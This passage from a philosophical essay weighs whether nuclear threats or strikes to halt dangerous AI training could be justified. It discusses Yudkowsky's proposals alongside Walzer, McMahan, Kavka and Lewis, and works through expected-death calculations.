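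Walzer defends nuclear deterrence on similar grounds. "We threaten evil in order not to do it", he writes, and the threat seems defensible because using the weapons would be so terrible. McMahan calls this absurd, since a country that gave up its nuclear weapons could not use them at all. Walzer might answer that the country would then be at the mercy of an enemy that kept its own. That answer is weaker for AI, because a state can refuse to make nuclear threats over training runs and still keep its arsenal to deter nuclear attack.

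The extinction of humanity would certainly be horrifying enough to count as a supreme emergency. It is harder to show that a particular project poses an imminent danger and that nothing milder than a nuclear threat would stop it. Britain in 1940 could not negotiate inspections with Hitler, but a government worried about a rival's data center can still try talks, sabotage or conventional force.

### What Yudkowsky proposed

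Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known moral case for using force against AI in a March 2023 TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. He expects everyone on Earth to die if anyone builds superhuman AI under present conditions, so he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs. He argued that governments should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and that countries with nuclear weapons should accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk from such runs.

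VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* reported that Yudkowsky wanted countries to threaten others with nuclear attack. He denied this in a note he added two days after the article appeared. He meant that a coalition should destroy a rogue data center with conventional weapons even if its owner threatened to retaliate with nuclear ones. He still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first.

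The article supports Yudkowsky's account, but it is easy to see why people misread it. It also said that preventing extinction by AI should take priority over preventing "a full nuclear exchange". In an unscripted discussion around the same time, he imagined a treaty under which the United States and China would both use nuclear weapons to enforce a ban. A commenter on his later post *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* brought this up, and another pointed out that he had since withdrawn the remark and apologized.

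In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), Yudkowsky considers what to do if North Korea, which he says may have about 50 nuclear bombs, built a secret data center with stolen chips. He would have diplomats tell North Korea to shut the site down or have it destroyed with conventional weapons. He doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, but he would carry out the threat despite that risk.

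He defends this as law enforcement. People can avoid the force behind tax laws by paying their taxes, and he wants governments to be able to avoid airstrikes by obeying a rule they know in advance. The rule would also bind the countries enforcing it. His ban has no exceptions for governments or militaries, and he wrote in 2023 that China would need to see that the United States was not seeking an advantage.

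His argument therefore does not support a country that threatens a rival's AI projects while continuing its own. In his view, American superintelligence would be as deadly as Chinese superintelligence, so stopping only one would save nobody.

The comparison with law is weakest when the target has never signed the treaty. Yudkowsky accepts that most agreements bind only their signatories and that attacking an outsider would be extraordinary. North Korea would have no more say in a rule made by a coalition than in one made by Washington alone. The coalition's rule would still be fairer, since its members would have given up what they demand that North Korea give up.

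Yudkowsky also says that making a threat is "not very morally distinct" from carrying it out, even if nobody ever has to do so. This is close to the Wrongful Intentions Principle, but he doesn't conclude that threats are always wrong. He thinks people who support them should be honest about the harm involved and then argue that it is justified.

### Counting expected deaths

One way to argue that threatening nuclear retaliation can be right is to compare the deaths the threat would be expected to prevent with those it would be expected to cause. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI will kill all 8 billion people on Earth, and that a threat would cut this to 2% but add a 3% chance of a war that kills 1 billion. The threat would then avert 0.08 × 8 billion = 640 million expected deaths and add 0.03 × 1 billion = 30 million, so it looks clearly worthwhile.

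Now suppose the threat cuts the chance of catastrophe only to 9.5% and adds a 5% chance of war. It then averts 40 million expected deaths but adds 50 million, so it does more harm than good even though AI is as dangerous as before.

| Chance of AI catastrophe without the threat | With the threat | Added chance of war | Expected deaths averted | Expected deaths added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 3% | 640 million | 30 million |
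| 10% | 9.5% | 5% | 40 million | 50 million |
| 1% | 0.2% | 3% | 64 million | 30 million |

By the arithmetic in the last row, even a 1% risk from AI justifies the threat if the threat removes four-fifths of that risk. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Yudkowsky's article expressed a common view of the dispute, writing that nearly everyone would agree his proposals are deranged if the risk is about 1%, and everyone would support them if it is 50% or more. People who find the threat crazy at 1% may reject this arithmetic, or they may doubt that a threat could work so well. That doubt is reasonable, because only three of the ten nuclear demands since 1945 succeeded.

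The figures also depend on the threat preventing the catastrophe for good. If the threat only delays a dangerous project by five years, and the project is no safer afterwards, the same people face the same 10% risk later. The delay would save lives only if people used the time to make AI safer or to agree on a lasting ban.

About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by five years would also lead to 30 million more deaths. That hardly matters in the first row of the table, but it makes the second row considerably worse.

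Many people also think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to save them. Suppose we count each death from the war as ten times as bad as a death from AI, because the threatening state would share the blame for it. The war deaths in the first row then count as 300 million, which is still less than the 640 million deaths averted. In the second row they count as 500 million, and only 40 million deaths are averted. Finnis, Boyle and Grisez would reject the threat in every row, because they don't think any number of lives saved can justify intending to kill innocent people.

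Kavka's later book *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* revises his third condition to account for probabilities. The risks and harms together must substantially favor having the intention, so a narrow advantage based on guesses would not be enough.

### Innocent developers and disputed dangers

Kavka wrote about deterring a wrongdoer, but a company that trains a model to discover medicines has not attacked anyone, even if the model turns out to be dangerous. We may still sometimes use force against people who endanger us innocently. If a driver has fallen asleep and his car is heading for a crowd, a bystander may stop the car even if this injures him. Similarly, a state might be justified in destroying a data center. But few people would say the bystander may threaten to kill the driver's family, and a nuclear threat against cities is more like that than like stopping the car.

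The danger from AI is also disputed. In the Cold War, both sides knew what a nuclear attack would do, but a government developing AI may believe that its project is safe, and many experts may agree. Lewis points out that a gamble can be the best choice given your beliefs and still be wrong if those beliefs are unreasonable given the evidence. A government that threatened nuclear war over AI would therefore need good evidence for its estimate of the risk. If sincere fear were enough, any nuclear-armed state could justify threatening war over any technology that frightened it. A government that was behind in the AI race would also have a selfish reason to exaggerate the risk.

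Most of the people a nuclear threat endangers have no say in the AI project it is meant to stop. Cold War threats also endangered people who had no say in the actions being deterred. Lewis described ordinary Soviet citizens as victims of their own government, and Gerald Dworkin, in *Nuclear Intentions* (1985), counts the citizens of third countries among the innocent. With AI, the connection between citizens and the decision is even weaker, because a private company may decide whether to train a model.

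But the people endangered by the AI didn't choose it either. Yudkowsky argues that a product that can kill people on the other side of the planet is a matter for international agreement, not just for the company and its customers. This is a powerful reason to stop a dangerous project. If the 10% estimate is right, the developer is imposing a terrible risk on billions of people. They have a serious complaint against the developer, but not against the inhabitants of the nearest city, who face the same risk from the AI as everyone else.

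A nuclear threat over AI also fails Kavka's first two conditions. It is probably unnecessary, because a state could threaten to destroy the project with conventional weapons instead, and the historical record gives little reason to think it would be very likely to work. So even someone who accepts Kavka's defense of intending to retaliate has no reason to extend it to AI.

The hardest case would be a project buried so deep that only a nuclear weapon could destroy it. A strike there would be meant to stop the project, not to punish a population, so Kavka's paradox might not arise. The strike would still have to be proportionate, with the deaths and the risk of escalation weighed against the danger. McMahan accepts that a limited nuclear strike on a remote military site could conceivably pass that test, though he thinks the risk of escalation rules out nearly all the uses that strategists consider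 realistic. Yudkowsky sees no need for such a strike, because a conventional missile "will do quite well". That is true of the large data centers of 2026, which stand above ground, but it may not be true of later ones.
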